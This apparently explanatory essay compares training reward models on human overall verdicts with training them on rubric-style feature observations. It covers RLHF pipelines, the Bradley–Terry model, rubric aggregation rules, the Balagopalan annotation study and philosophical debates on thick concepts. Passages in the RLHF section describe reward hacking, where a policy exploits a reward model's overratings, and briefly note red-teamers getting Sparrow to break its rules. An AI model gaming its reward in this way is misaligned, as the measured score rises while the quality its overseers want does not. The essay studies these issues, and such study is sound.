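# Should reward models be trained on judgments or on the facts behind them?

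## What a reward model learns from verdicts and from observations

A reward model takes an output from an AI system, such as a chatbot's answer, and gives it a numerical score. Developers use these scores to train a second model, the policy, pushing it more strongly towards outputs that score higher. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and it matters most when nobody can write a formula for success. A programmer can check code by running it, but no such test exists for whether a reply to a worried patient is considerate. People therefore label examples of such replies, and the reward model learns to predict the labels they would give to new ones.

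Developers can ask those people for a verdict, meaning an overall judgment of an output, such as that one answer is better than another or that a post breaks the rule. Or they can ask for observations, each of which records only whether the output has one particular feature. An aggregation rule, which may be a formula or a looser procedure, then has to combine the observations into a score.

### From labels to a trained policy

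Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the classic pipeline into three steps: train a language model to follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Most later work starts from the recipe that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used to build OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The team hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine machine-written answers to each prompt in a further set of about 33,000. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and each pair is one verdict. The reward model was a smaller copy of the fine-tuned network with its last layer removed, so that it output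 a single number instead of text.

The last step needs no human labels. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm (in this case PPO, proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The quantity it maximises, averaged over many prompts and answers, is

$$r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

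Here x is the prompt, y the answer, and r_θ(x,y) the score from a reward model with parameters θ. The fraction compares the answer's probability under the current policy with its probability before this step began, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an approximation. A policy that moves far enough will produce answers that the reward model overrates, which is a form of reward hacking, where the measured reward rises but the thing it was meant to measure does not.

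The labels can also come from a judge model, a language model that stands in for the human annotator, mainly because it costs less. Lambert puts the cost of one piece of human preference data at a dollar or more, and one from a frontier model at less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while machine labels are consistent but share the same biases.

### The same two answers, labelled twice

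Suppose a patient tells a chatbot that the usual dose of a painkiller has stopped working and asks whether it is safe to double it. Answer A is correct but rather curt, giving only the daily limit and a warning that exceeding it can damage the liver. Answer B is warm and suggests seeing a doctor, but the limit it gives is too high.

An annotator who compares the two and prefers A leaves one record behind: A is better than B. To turn many such records into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that people choose the stronger item more often, though not always. As a formula,

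$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

P(A ≻ B) is the probability that an annotator prefers A, r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If three in four annotators prefer A, the best-fitting score for A is about 1.1 higher than the score for B. Training searches for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all pairs. This loss is 0.69 for a pair with equal scores and 0.29 when the preferred answer scores 1.1 higher.

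Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained game-playing agents this way in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, and had to rescale their reward model at regular intervals because its scale was arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. In practice, if A and B were both dangerous, the comparison would still produce a winner, and nothing in the label would show that neither answer should have been given.

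An annotator who records observations about the same two answers fills in a short form instead. The weights below come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which sets them by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. The class assigned to each line is an assumption made for this example.

| Observation | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
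|---|---|---|---|
| States the dose limit correctly | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Names the liver risk | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Advises seeing a doctor | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Is polite | 0.3 | no | yes |

Each line is a criterion, one checkable requirement, and the weighted list as a whole is a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues turn it into a reward with a normalised weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

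The rubric has k criteria, w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j(x,y) is 1 if answer y to prompt x meets that criterion and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1, so scores are comparable between long and short rubrics. Answer A scores 1.7 out of 2.7, or 0.63, and answer B scores 1.0 out of 2.7, or 0.37. With equal weights they would tie at 0.5. The observations are the same under both weightings, so the preference for A comes entirely from the weights.

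Medical evaluation already works much like this. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations, includes rubrics that physicians wrote. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied these rubrics to 3,474 of Google's AI-written search answers, with a median of 12 criteria per answer. Some criteria were about seeking care or seeing a doctor, and 12,218 of the 41,180 total described content to avoid.

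Faults of that kind raise a difficulty for the plain sum. The form above has the same "no" for an answer that gives a wrong limit and for one that gives no limit at all, although the first could kill someone. A fifth criterion, "states an unsafe limit", with a weight of −0.8, would separate them, but there are several ways to count it. HealthBench, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) sets out, subtracts points for a fault and divides by the positive points alone. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives credit for avoiding the fault and divides by the sum of all weights, ignoring their signs. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for models that answer questions about images, one confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for everything else. Applied to the two answers, the rules give:

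| Aggregation rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the fault, divide by positive weights | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Credit its avoidance, divide by all weights | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Let the fault veto all other credit | 0.63 | 0 |

All three rank A first. They disagree about whether B deserves any credit for its politeness and its advice to see a doctor when it also gave a patient an unsafe number. That disagreement is more about medicine and values than about arithmetic.

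A single comparison gives the reward model at most one bit of information. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that preferences convey only a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. Four yes/no observations on each of two answers could carry up to eight bits, and they show where the answers differ. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) calculates informally that when a judge combines K equally weighted criteria into one verdict, the information about any single criterion shrinks by a factor on the order of K². With the painkiller rubric's four criteria, about a sixteenth would remain. The calculation assumes, however, that the criteria on the list are the ones that matter.

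The same assumption underlies an asymmetry that Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Anyone who has the criterion labels for two answers can compute both scores and see which answer wins, but nobody can work back from "A is better" to the criteria that A met. The computed preference follows from the rubric, however, and matches the annotator's only if the list of criteria is complete and the weights are right. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), on training software-writing agents, similarly describes comparison as giving direct relative guidance without an absolute scale, and rubric grading as giving an absolute score that depends on how complete and well calibrated the rubric is.

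### Whole or part, evaluating or observing

Discussions of "fine-grained" feedback often conflate two largely unrelated distinctions. The first is how much text the label covers, which may be the entire answer or a single sentence or reasoning step. The second is whether the annotator evaluates that text (is it good?) or observes something about it (does it contain X?). Shan and Shao (2026) make the same separation in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, noting that breaking an objective into checklist items differs from scoring shorter stretches of text.

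| | Evaluating: is it good? | Observing: does it have feature X? |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole output** | Pairwise preference: "A is better than B" | Rubric item: "the answer names the liver risk" |
| **Part of the output** | Sentence rating: "the second sentence is poor" | Step label: "this step of the calculation is correct" |

A rubric item usually applies to the whole answer, even when it asks about a narrow feature. A sentence rating covers only a few words, but it is still a verdict.

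Step labels, which are used in process supervision, are the hardest entry to classify because "correct" sounds like praise. Lambert notes that these labels need not show whether the model is on the right path, only whether the step is correct, and a correct step can be useless. The label is therefore an observation, at least in mathematics, where a checker can settle whether a step is correct. If annotators had to say whether a step was a good one to take next, they would be evaluating it, and the entry would belong one column to the left.

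The line between the columns is not sharp elsewhere either. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) compared annotators' answers about features with their answers about rule-breaking. They knew that some of the features were partly subjective, such as whether a dog is "large". They note that there is often no ground truth about what counts as dehumanising speech. The word also condemns what it describes, so an annotator who ticks "dehumanising" has nearly given a verdict.

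So observations lie on a scale, from those that are easy to check to those that depend on judgment. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) divides criteria coarsely in its software into "verifiable" ones, which a program can match against a known target, and "fuzzy" ones, which still need a reader's understanding of language. In the painkiller rubric, the dose limit is near the verifiable end because it can be checked against the package leaflet. The liver risk takes a little interpretation. "Advises seeing a doctor" is less clear, since "ask your pharmacist if you are worried" may or may not count, and politeness is close to a matter of taste. Xie and colleagues found the same pattern when a human annotator rechecked 600 criterion labels from GPT-4o. The annotator and GPT-4o agreed on about 91% of the labels, by weight, and the disagreements clustered in criteria such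 as completeness, specificity and clarity.

Researchers can also move a question along the scale deliberately. Ouyang and colleagues first asked their contractors whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it took too much guessing about how people would use the text. They instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

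### What people are asked, what the model predicts, and what combines the parts

Three decisions in a training pipeline can be made independently: which question the annotator answers, which label the model learns to predict, and who or what combines the parts into a score.

InstructGPT's contractors rated each output from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes/no questions about it, including whether it made things up and whether it gave harmful advice. Those answers were used to evaluate the finished models, but the reward model was trained only on rankings, so its training data didn't record how each contractor weighed, say, honesty against usefulness.

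Gunjal and colleagues varied the third decision and kept the criteria fixed. In their explicit version, a judge model checks each criterion separately, and a weighted sum of the results gives the reward. In the implicit version, the judge receives the whole list, with labels such as "essential" attached, and returns one mark from 1 to 10. The implicit reward is therefore a verdict, though one informed by a checklist, and the trade-offs between criteria are again hidden.

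Human verdicts can also shape a rubric without entering the final score. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write a rubric for each research question, and rewards it partly on whether the rubric ranks the report people preferred above the one they rejected.

Industry practice has moved towards criteria, though not all the way to fixed formulas. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that, for tasks that are hard to verify, it has stopped using conventional reward models that output a single number. It instead uses rubric-guided training data and a generative reward model, which reasons in text before it scores. The model being trained does this judging itself. Shan and Shao list Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 as other systems with rubric-like criteria in their training or data pipelines, but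 note that the public documentation is often incomplete.

Opinion is divided on what to collect from annotators. Some would ask for verdicts, because they think people judge an output as a whole, in a way that no list of its features reproduces. Others would ask for observations and apply a stated rule to them, so that anyone can see what raises the score and argue with the weights. A third group would collect both, using the verdicts to fit or test the rule and the observations to explain the verdicts.

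## The case for asking annotators for verdicts

The simplest argument for collecting verdicts is that they are what the system is meant to predict. If a forum wants software to remove the posts its moderators would remove, the moderators' own decisions are the most direct evidence of which posts those are. A label such as "contains an insult" bears on removal only through a rule that combines such labels into a decision, and that rule may be wrong.

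The argument works only if the goal is to reproduce the moderators' judgment. A forum that thinks its moderators are careless and wants software that does better has no reason to copy them. Where people's judgment is the standard, the case for verdicts is strong if people can judge things they cannot fully explain, and if applying a rule to separately collected observations gives different answers from having people who know the rule apply it themselves.

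### Easy to recognise, hard to write down

The first claim goes back to early work on training from human preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to write a reward for that from the robot's sensor readings, but a person can watch two attempts and say which went better. People can do this even for tasks they could not perform themselves. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, without anyone having to define a backflip, from about 900 comparisons between short video clips, which took less than an hour of human time.

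This is a good argument against computing a reward directly from raw data. It is weaker against using observations, because people can also recognise politeness or a clear explanation without defining it, and an annotator can tick a box for each. But an observation-based reward does require someone to write down the list of features and the rule that combines them. The argument still applies there, because a person may be able to choose between a safe answer and a concise one without being able to say how much weight to give safety and concision.

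*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes what happens when nobody states that rate. A judge model that receives the criteria without weights will still pick a winner, even when the result depends entirely on the weights, as it does with the two painkiller answers. The model may pick the answer a human evaluator prefers, but the rubric doesn't state the trade-off behind that choice.

The paper also tests stated rules on criterion scores that people gave. A cautious rule picks a winner only when one response is no worse on any criterion and better on at least one. Its choice differed from the human evaluator's on 0.9% of the pairs it decided. On the further pairs that only an explicit trade-off could decide, the trade-off's choice differed from the evaluator's 3.9% of the time. A supporter of verdicts would predict this rise, but it is small.

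### Four invented rules

The main evidence for the second claim is the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues. It grew out of a project on how a model can justify its predictions, according to Zewe's MIT News article *Study: AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations*. While gathering data, the team noticed that people sometimes labelled the same item differently depending on whether they were asked about its features or about a rule.

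To test this, the team invented four codes of conduct, modelled on real dress codes, school meal policies, building pet policies and forum guidelines. Each code named three features, any one of which was a violation.

| Setting | Features that break the rule | Average absolute gap between conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (office or school) | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | about 10 points |
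| Meal (school) | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | about 20 points |
| Pet (apartment building) | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | about 20 points |
| Comment (online forum) | Negative remarks about race, gender, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | about 10 points |

Each setting had 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people in each condition labelled each one. In the descriptive condition, annotators said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. In the normative condition, they read the rule, said whether the photograph or comment broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. Nobody labelled the same setting under both conditions.

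An if-then rule turned the descriptive answers into violations: if an annotator ticked any of the three features, that annotator counted as having found one. For object i, the two labels to compare are therefore

$$d_i = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{a=1}^{20}\max\left(f_{i1}^{a},\,f_{i2}^{a},\,f_{i3}^{a}\right), \qquad n_i = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{b=1}^{20} v_i^{b}$$

Here f is 1 if descriptive annotator a ticked the feature and 0 if not, and v is 1 if normative annotator b said that the object broke the rule. Both d and n are shares of annotators, and they would differ only by chance if reporting the features and applying the rule were the same task.

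The two sets of labels differed by more than that, mostly because people found more violations when they did not know they were looking for any. Suppose 11 of 20 people tick at least one forbidden feature for a photograph of a dog. With a gap of 20 percentage points, only 7 of 20 would say the dog breaks the rule. Software that follows the majority would turn the dog away on the first set of labels and admit it on the second.

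Some of the absolute gap is noise. Two groups of 20 drawn from one evenly divided population would differ by about 13 points on average, so a gap of 10 points for clothing and comments is weak evidence by itself. The signed gap, the average of d − n, is better evidence because chance differences largely cancel out over 2,000 objects. It was 15 to 20 points for meals and pets, below 8 for clothing and comments, and statistically significant in all four settings.

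The same caution applies to individual objects. Balagopalan and colleagues tested each object separately and found a significant difference for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. A test at the 5% level can flag up to 5% of objects when there is no real difference, so chance alone could explain the figure for comments. Among contentious meals, which the team defined as those with at least 20% disagreement in the descriptive condition, the share was 63%.

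The if-then rule is only part of the explanation, because the observations themselves also changed. Annotators reported 11 of the 12 features less often in the normative condition than in the descriptive one. For example, they were less likely to call a skirt short when that meant the wearer had broken the dress code than when they were only describing the photograph. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone, but did not test this.

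They also tested several more ordinary explanations, including that the descriptive annotators lacked context, since "high skin exposure" means one thing at the office and another on a night out. A third group answered the feature questions after reading what they were for, such as deciding whether the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". Their answers still differed significantly from the normative ones in every setting. The added context made no significant difference for meals and pets, and for comments it raised the share with a significant gap from about 4% to 10%.

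Question order did not explain the result either, since verdicts on a subsample were much the same whether annotators gave them before or after ticking the features. It also did not matter whether the question was about violating the rule or complying with it. The gap remained after the team controlled for what it knew of the annotators' age and gender.

### What the labels did to classifiers

The team then trained classifiers on one set of labels or the other, using ResNet-50 for the images and ALBERT, a small language model, for the comments. Each classifier learned to predict the violation and the three features together. The team tested all of them on normative labels for objects absent from the training data.

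In all four settings, classifiers trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and raised more false alarms than those trained on verdicts. We would expect training on verdicts to have some advantage, since the test labels were themselves verdicts, but the loss from using descriptive labels was surprisingly large. It was about as bad as corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels at random, or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. For comments, switching ALBERT from descriptive labels to verdicts raised accuracy by 5.54%, while replacing it with the larger model BERT and keeping the descriptive labels raised it by 2.12%. That comparison is rough because results for comments varied a good deal between training runs.

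If these figures carry over to other tasks, many developers who spend heavily on larger models and more data might gain more by changing the question they ask annotators. This need not add much to the cost. The team paid annotators about $23,800 for the four datasets, with slightly higher pay for the normative task because it took slightly longer. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that anyone who buys or reuses a model at least test it on verdicts from the setting where they plan to use it.

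It is uncertain whether the figures carry over. The annotators were US and Canadian residents working on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They had no stake in the rules, which were invented and had only three features each. The team chose objects that arguably had at least one forbidden feature, so borderline cases were probably more common than among ordinary posts or photographs. The team trained only small yes-or-no classifiers, not a reward model for a chatbot or a policy against one.

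### Tests on language models

No direct replication has surfaced among machine-learning preprints. The original researchers told Zewe that they wanted to repeat the study with expert annotators, such as doctors or lawyers, which would address the study's most obvious weakness.

The nearest parallel with language models comes from Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. They had six judge models assess 500 exchanges between users and AI systems against 57 simplified rules from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for how its models should behave. Each model checked each exchange against each rule in a separate query, and also against the whole set at once. If breaking one rule counts as breaking the set, the two methods should agree.

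The methods often disagreed, on roughly 10 to 30% of exchanges with only two rules and on 40 to 80% with all 57. The judge models were almost always more lenient when they saw the rules together. In one exchange, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI system replied that it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5, acting as judge, found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when it saw the full set.

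Part of this could be errors adding up across rules. A judge that wrongly flags each rule 1% of the time, independently, will flag at least one of 57 rules in 44% of harmless exchanges. But the answers about individual rules changed too. When Liao and colleagues had the judges list a finding for every rule before giving the overall verdict, the verdict matched the list almost perfectly. The judges were more lenient in the list than when asked about each rule separately, much as the Mechanical Turk workers reported fewer features once they knew the rule.

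This is still not a replication, because both methods collect judgments about whether a rule has been broken, not plain observations. Liao and colleagues also take the opposite view of the leniency, regarding it as a defect that can quietly turn a strict prohibition into a soft one. They trained one judge, Gemma-4-31B, to bring its overall verdicts into line with its rule-by-rule answers, which cut the inconsistency on new exchanges from 71% to 38%. They add that training in the other direction would have been equally valid. Anyone who wants a system to judge as people do would need human verdicts on the same exchanges to find out which view people endorse.

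On factual questions, judging an answer as a whole is sometimes, but not always, more accurate than first splitting it into separate claims. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared the two methods for checking whether reference material supported an answer. Judging the whole answer was 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points more accurate on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers, and 1.75 to 7 points more accurate on QAMPARI, where the answers are long lists. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, splitting was at least as accurate for all four judge models and significantly more accurate for two.

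Replacing human observers with judge models could make labels even harsher, for a reason unrelated to facts and norms. For *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts checked rubric items on each of 100 samples, and three judge models checked the same items. When the experts found an item unmet, the judge models agreed 89 to 98% of the time, but they were less likely than the experts to mark an item as met. The paper attributes this to people and models treating partial fulfilment differently.

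*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) uses "descriptive" to mean predicting what the world will do, including its discrimination, whereas in the experiment with dress codes and dogs it means reporting what is in the photograph. To measure what they call normative–descriptive calibration, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave six language models 697 scenarios with two equally qualified candidates from different demographic groups, and asked either who was likely to be chosen or who should be. In one hiring scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that the more privileged candidate would get the interview and recommended the other one. A model could separate prediction from recommendation perfectly in this way and still report features differently when a rule depends on them.

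### Words that describe and judge at once

Philosophers have long argued that some judgments cannot be split into a neutral description and a separate evaluation. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams called concepts such as courage, cruelty and selfishness "thick" because they both describe and evaluate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, he thought that the world guides how these concepts are used and that their use guides action. An act has to meet some factual condition to be selfish, such as putting oneself before others, and calling it selfish usually gives a reason against it. "Good" and "wrong" are thin concepts because they evaluate an act but describe very little about it. Hilary Putnam used thick concepts in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) to argue that facts and values are entangled. For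 example, a historian who calls a king cruel both describes his reign and condemns it.

Many rules for online content rely on such words, including "obscene", "threatening" and "dehumanising". If Williams and Putnam are right, annotators cannot supply only the facts and leave the values to an aggregation rule, because questions that use these words already involve values.

John McDowell sharpened the argument. If "lewd" meant only some neutral description, such as "overtly sexual", plus disapproval, then someone who had learned the description could pick out everything a strict community calls lewd without understanding why its members disapprove. McDowell thought that this outsider would go wrong on new cases, because only someone who can enter into the community's point of view can see what the cases have in common. If so, no neutral description covers exactly the same cases as the word.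 An annotator who ticks "overtly sexual" on a form is in the outsider's position, and the resulting labels will diverge from the community's verdicts.

Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka give the best reply. They accept that the outsider fails but deny that this makes the concept indivisible. On their analysis, calling a distribution of goods "just" means roughly that it is good and that it has certain unspecified features that make any distribution with them good. The outsider fails because they don't know which features those are. Someone who shares the community's values might be able to name the features, which could then go into a rubric.

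McDowell's argument seems to support training on verdicts, but it also counts against it. A reward model trained on verdicts is an outsider too, since it learns from examples and has no stake in the community's way of life. If only people who can take up the community's outlook can extend "lewd" to new cases, training on verdicts should also fail. If the reward model succeeds, it has presumably found some pattern in the cases, whether or not anyone can put it into words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for this, since a neutral pattern could match a thick word without being part of its meaning, as H₂O matches "water". Language models also may not be complete outsiders. According to *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), their judgments about rule violations depend on a rule's purpose as well as its wording, as people's do.

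The remaining argument is more practical. Annotators need to know the purpose of a word like "dehumanising" before they can apply it as the community does. A form that hides that purpose to keep the labels neutral may make the labels worse.

### Features that change sides

Jonathan Dancy's moral particularism challenges the weights in a rubric. Dancy holds that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing in another, or count against it. This view is called holism about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses the example of a funny remark. The humour is usually a reason to make the remark, but it may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive, and a stronger reason than usual if the mood is unduly sombre.

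A weighted sum with fixed weights assumes the opposite. In the painkiller rubric, advice to see a doctor always earned 0.7. It would earn that score even if the patient had already swallowed a dangerous amount, when advice to book an appointment could delay an emergency call. An annotator comparing two answers to that patient would presumably notice the danger.

The standard reply is that a rule can take context into account. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge point out that holism is compatible with principles so long as the ways in which context matters follow a pattern. Kant, hardly an enemy of principles, arguably thought that a person's happiness counts in favour of an action only when the moral law permits it. In a rubric, the fix is an extra term. Let c be 1 if the answer advises seeing a doctor, and e be 1 if the patient has already taken an overdose. The advice then contributes

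$$c\,(0.7 - 1.0\,e)$$

to the score, which is 0.7 in the ordinary case and −0.3 in the emergency.

Particularists answer that the exceptions have exceptions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of killing, which is wrong except in self-defence, unless the self-defence is excessive, and so on. In practice, the problem is the number of cases. Twelve yes/no features can occur in 4,096 combinations, and nobody will write a weight for each. An annotator who gives a verdict has to judge only the combination at hand.

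Yet a reward model has to apply what it learns from a limited number of verdicts to cases it has never seen. This raises an objection to particularism that Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith made about people. Their paper, *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, describes someone whose verdict changes with each new piece of descriptive information. They condemn a broken promise, approve of it on learning that it saved a life, and condemn it again on learning that it led to many more deaths. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that nobody can meet every right action in advance, so people could learn to use the word "right" only if right actions had something in common. Dancy replied that typical examples are enough. People learn what a bird is from its usual traits, such as flying and having feathers, and they still recognise a penguin as a bird even though it can't fly.

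A reward model could learn under either account, because it needs some regularity but not a simple one. Without any regularity, verdicts would be as useless for training as observations. The more modest point that context changes what a feature is worth is a good objection to using one list of fixed weights for every prompt. It is a much weaker objection to a rubric that a physician writes for a single conversation, because the physician already knows the context.

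Rebecca Stangl, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, argues that a virtue such as mercy can make an action worse when it gets in the way of justice, whereas a vice always counts against an action. Her view suggests a compromise in which a developer could safely fix the penalties for faults in advance and would need case-by-case verdicts mainly for merits.

### Whose standard the verdict applies

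A team that collects verdicts still has to tell annotators whose standard to use. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two approaches. Under the descriptive paradigm, annotators give their own opinions, so the labels record in detail what people believe. Under the prescriptive paradigm, annotators set their opinions aside and apply the one view set out in the team's written guidelines. The descriptive paradigm would suit a researcher studying how groups differ over hate speech, while the prescriptive paradigm would suit a company that has to enforce its own content policy.

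To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition.

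| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. People given the short definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave their own opinions, and members of both groups tended to disagree among themselves about the same posts. Telling people to apply a standard evidently achieves little unless it is written out at length.

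The term "descriptive" can be confusing here, because this use of it has nothing to do with listing features. It is more useful to treat whether annotators apply their own judgment or a written standard as independent of whether they give a verdict or report a feature, such as obscene language. Balagopalan and colleagues say that both of Röttger's paradigms would count as descriptive in their own scheme, since both ask whether a post is hateful and neither asks whether it breaks a policy. That seems hasty, because asking whether a post meets written criteria for hate speech is very close to asking whether it breaks a rule against hate speech.

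Both paradigms have drawbacks. A survey of opinions needs dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item to represent a population, and when two of them disagree, it is hard to tell whether their values differ or one of them made a mistake. With written guidelines, a disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, and the team can act on either. But the team has to choose one view to enforce, which can exclude minorities who had no part in the choice, and no guidelines cover every case.

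Whether annotators follow their own standards or guidelines determines what a reward model's score means. If they follow their own standards and the developer pools their comparisons, the score reflects a mixture of views that may not match any one annotator's. If they follow guidelines, the score reflects those guidelines, which outsiders can read and dispute if the company publishes them. Facebook's instructions to its moderators ran to 300 pages when a whistleblower shared them in 2021. Guidelines that long tell annotators in detail how to choose between labels, so a company that collects verdicts this way has already written down much of what it would need for an aggregation rule.

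## The case for asking for observations and applying a stated rule

A company with 300 pages of guidelines could stop asking its moderators for decisions and instead ask them to report facts, such as whether a post contains a threat or names a private person. The company would then apply a published rule to their reports to reach a decision. Supporters of this approach can accept that an experienced moderator recognises a bad post on sight and still want a record of what the moderator saw.

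Supporters of this approach hope to make errors easier to find and correct. In the painkiller example, anyone with the package leaflet can see that "B states the dose limit correctly" is false, but they can't look up whether "A is better than B". People can also read the rule and change it. If the clinic that runs the chatbot decides to double the weight given to advice to see a doctor, it can rescore every answer on file, and A and B will tie at 0.5. A clinic that had collected only comparisons would have to ask its annotators again. Each completed form also contains more information than a single choice, so a reward model should learn more from the same number of answers. And if the finished chatbot starts giving unsafe dose limits very politely, its developers can find out whether the checker misread the limits or the rule gave politeness too much weight.

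Labels can be checked only if they are factual. The other advantages require only that the labels be separate, and separate scores out of ten for accuracy and tone would provide most of those advantages too.

### One question per rule

Three systems from before 2025 set the pattern for later work. They used much weaker models than today's, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

The earliest example is Sparrow, a chatbot for answering factual questions, which Glaese and colleagues (2022) describe in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. The team wrote 23 rules in plain language, including one against pretending to have a human identity, and asked raters about each rule separately. The team then trained a rule model on these labels to estimate whether a conversation broke a given rule. Raters also compared answers, and a second model was trained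 to predict their preferences. The final reward was the sum of the two models' scores.

People who set out to make Sparrow break its rules succeeded 8% of the time. Narrow questions also produced better labels than a general question about harm. Agreement between raters was 0.53 for specific rules and 0.37 for harm in general. A classifier trained on the specific labels reached an AUC of 0.85, against 0.77 for one trained on the general labels. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random violation above a random acceptable answer, so guessing gives 0.5.)

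Sparrow only partly follows this approach, because deciding whether an answer broke a rule is still a small judgment, and half of the reward came from preferences. DeepMind (2022), which built Sparrow, called the rules preliminary and said a better set would need input from policymakers, social scientists and others. Sparrow could also follow the rules and still show biases that appear only across many answers. No question about a single answer can detect these biases, and comparing answers two at a time would probably miss them too.

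### Errors marked where they occur

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, came closer to collecting plain observations. Their annotators read a model's answers to factual questions, alongside the passages that the answers were supposed to rest on, and marked three kinds of error. They marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent phrases and false or unverifiable statements at the place where they occurred, and missing information for the answer as a whole. A separate reward model learned each kind. Leaving out the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the total reward for an answer y was

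$$R(y) = 0.3\sum_{i} r^{\text{rel}}_i + 0.5\sum_{j} r^{\text{fact}}_j + 0.3\, r^{\text{comp}}$$

The relevance model scores phrase i +1 if it detects no error and −1 if it detects one, and the factuality model scores sentence j the same way. The last term scores completeness, using a model trained on comparisons that the team derived from the annotations. During training, the policy receives each reward at the end of the phrase or sentence it applies to, so the reward also shows where the error is.

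For comparison, the same workers gave ordinary preferences between four answers to each question. Both tasks took about six minutes per question. The policy trained on located errors made fewer errors of fact and relevance than the one trained on preferences, and its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. The preference-trained policy had learned to maximise overall quality, but annotators rated the other policy better on this measure in 30.5% of 200 cases and worse in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. Chance could easily produce that margin.

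Some of the gain may come from locating the errors rather than observing them. In a separate experiment on toxic language, Wu and colleagues kept the same toxicity classifier and changed only how often the policy received the classifier's score. Scoring after each sentence instead of once at the end reduced measured toxicity from 0.130 to 0.081, on a scale from 0 to 1.

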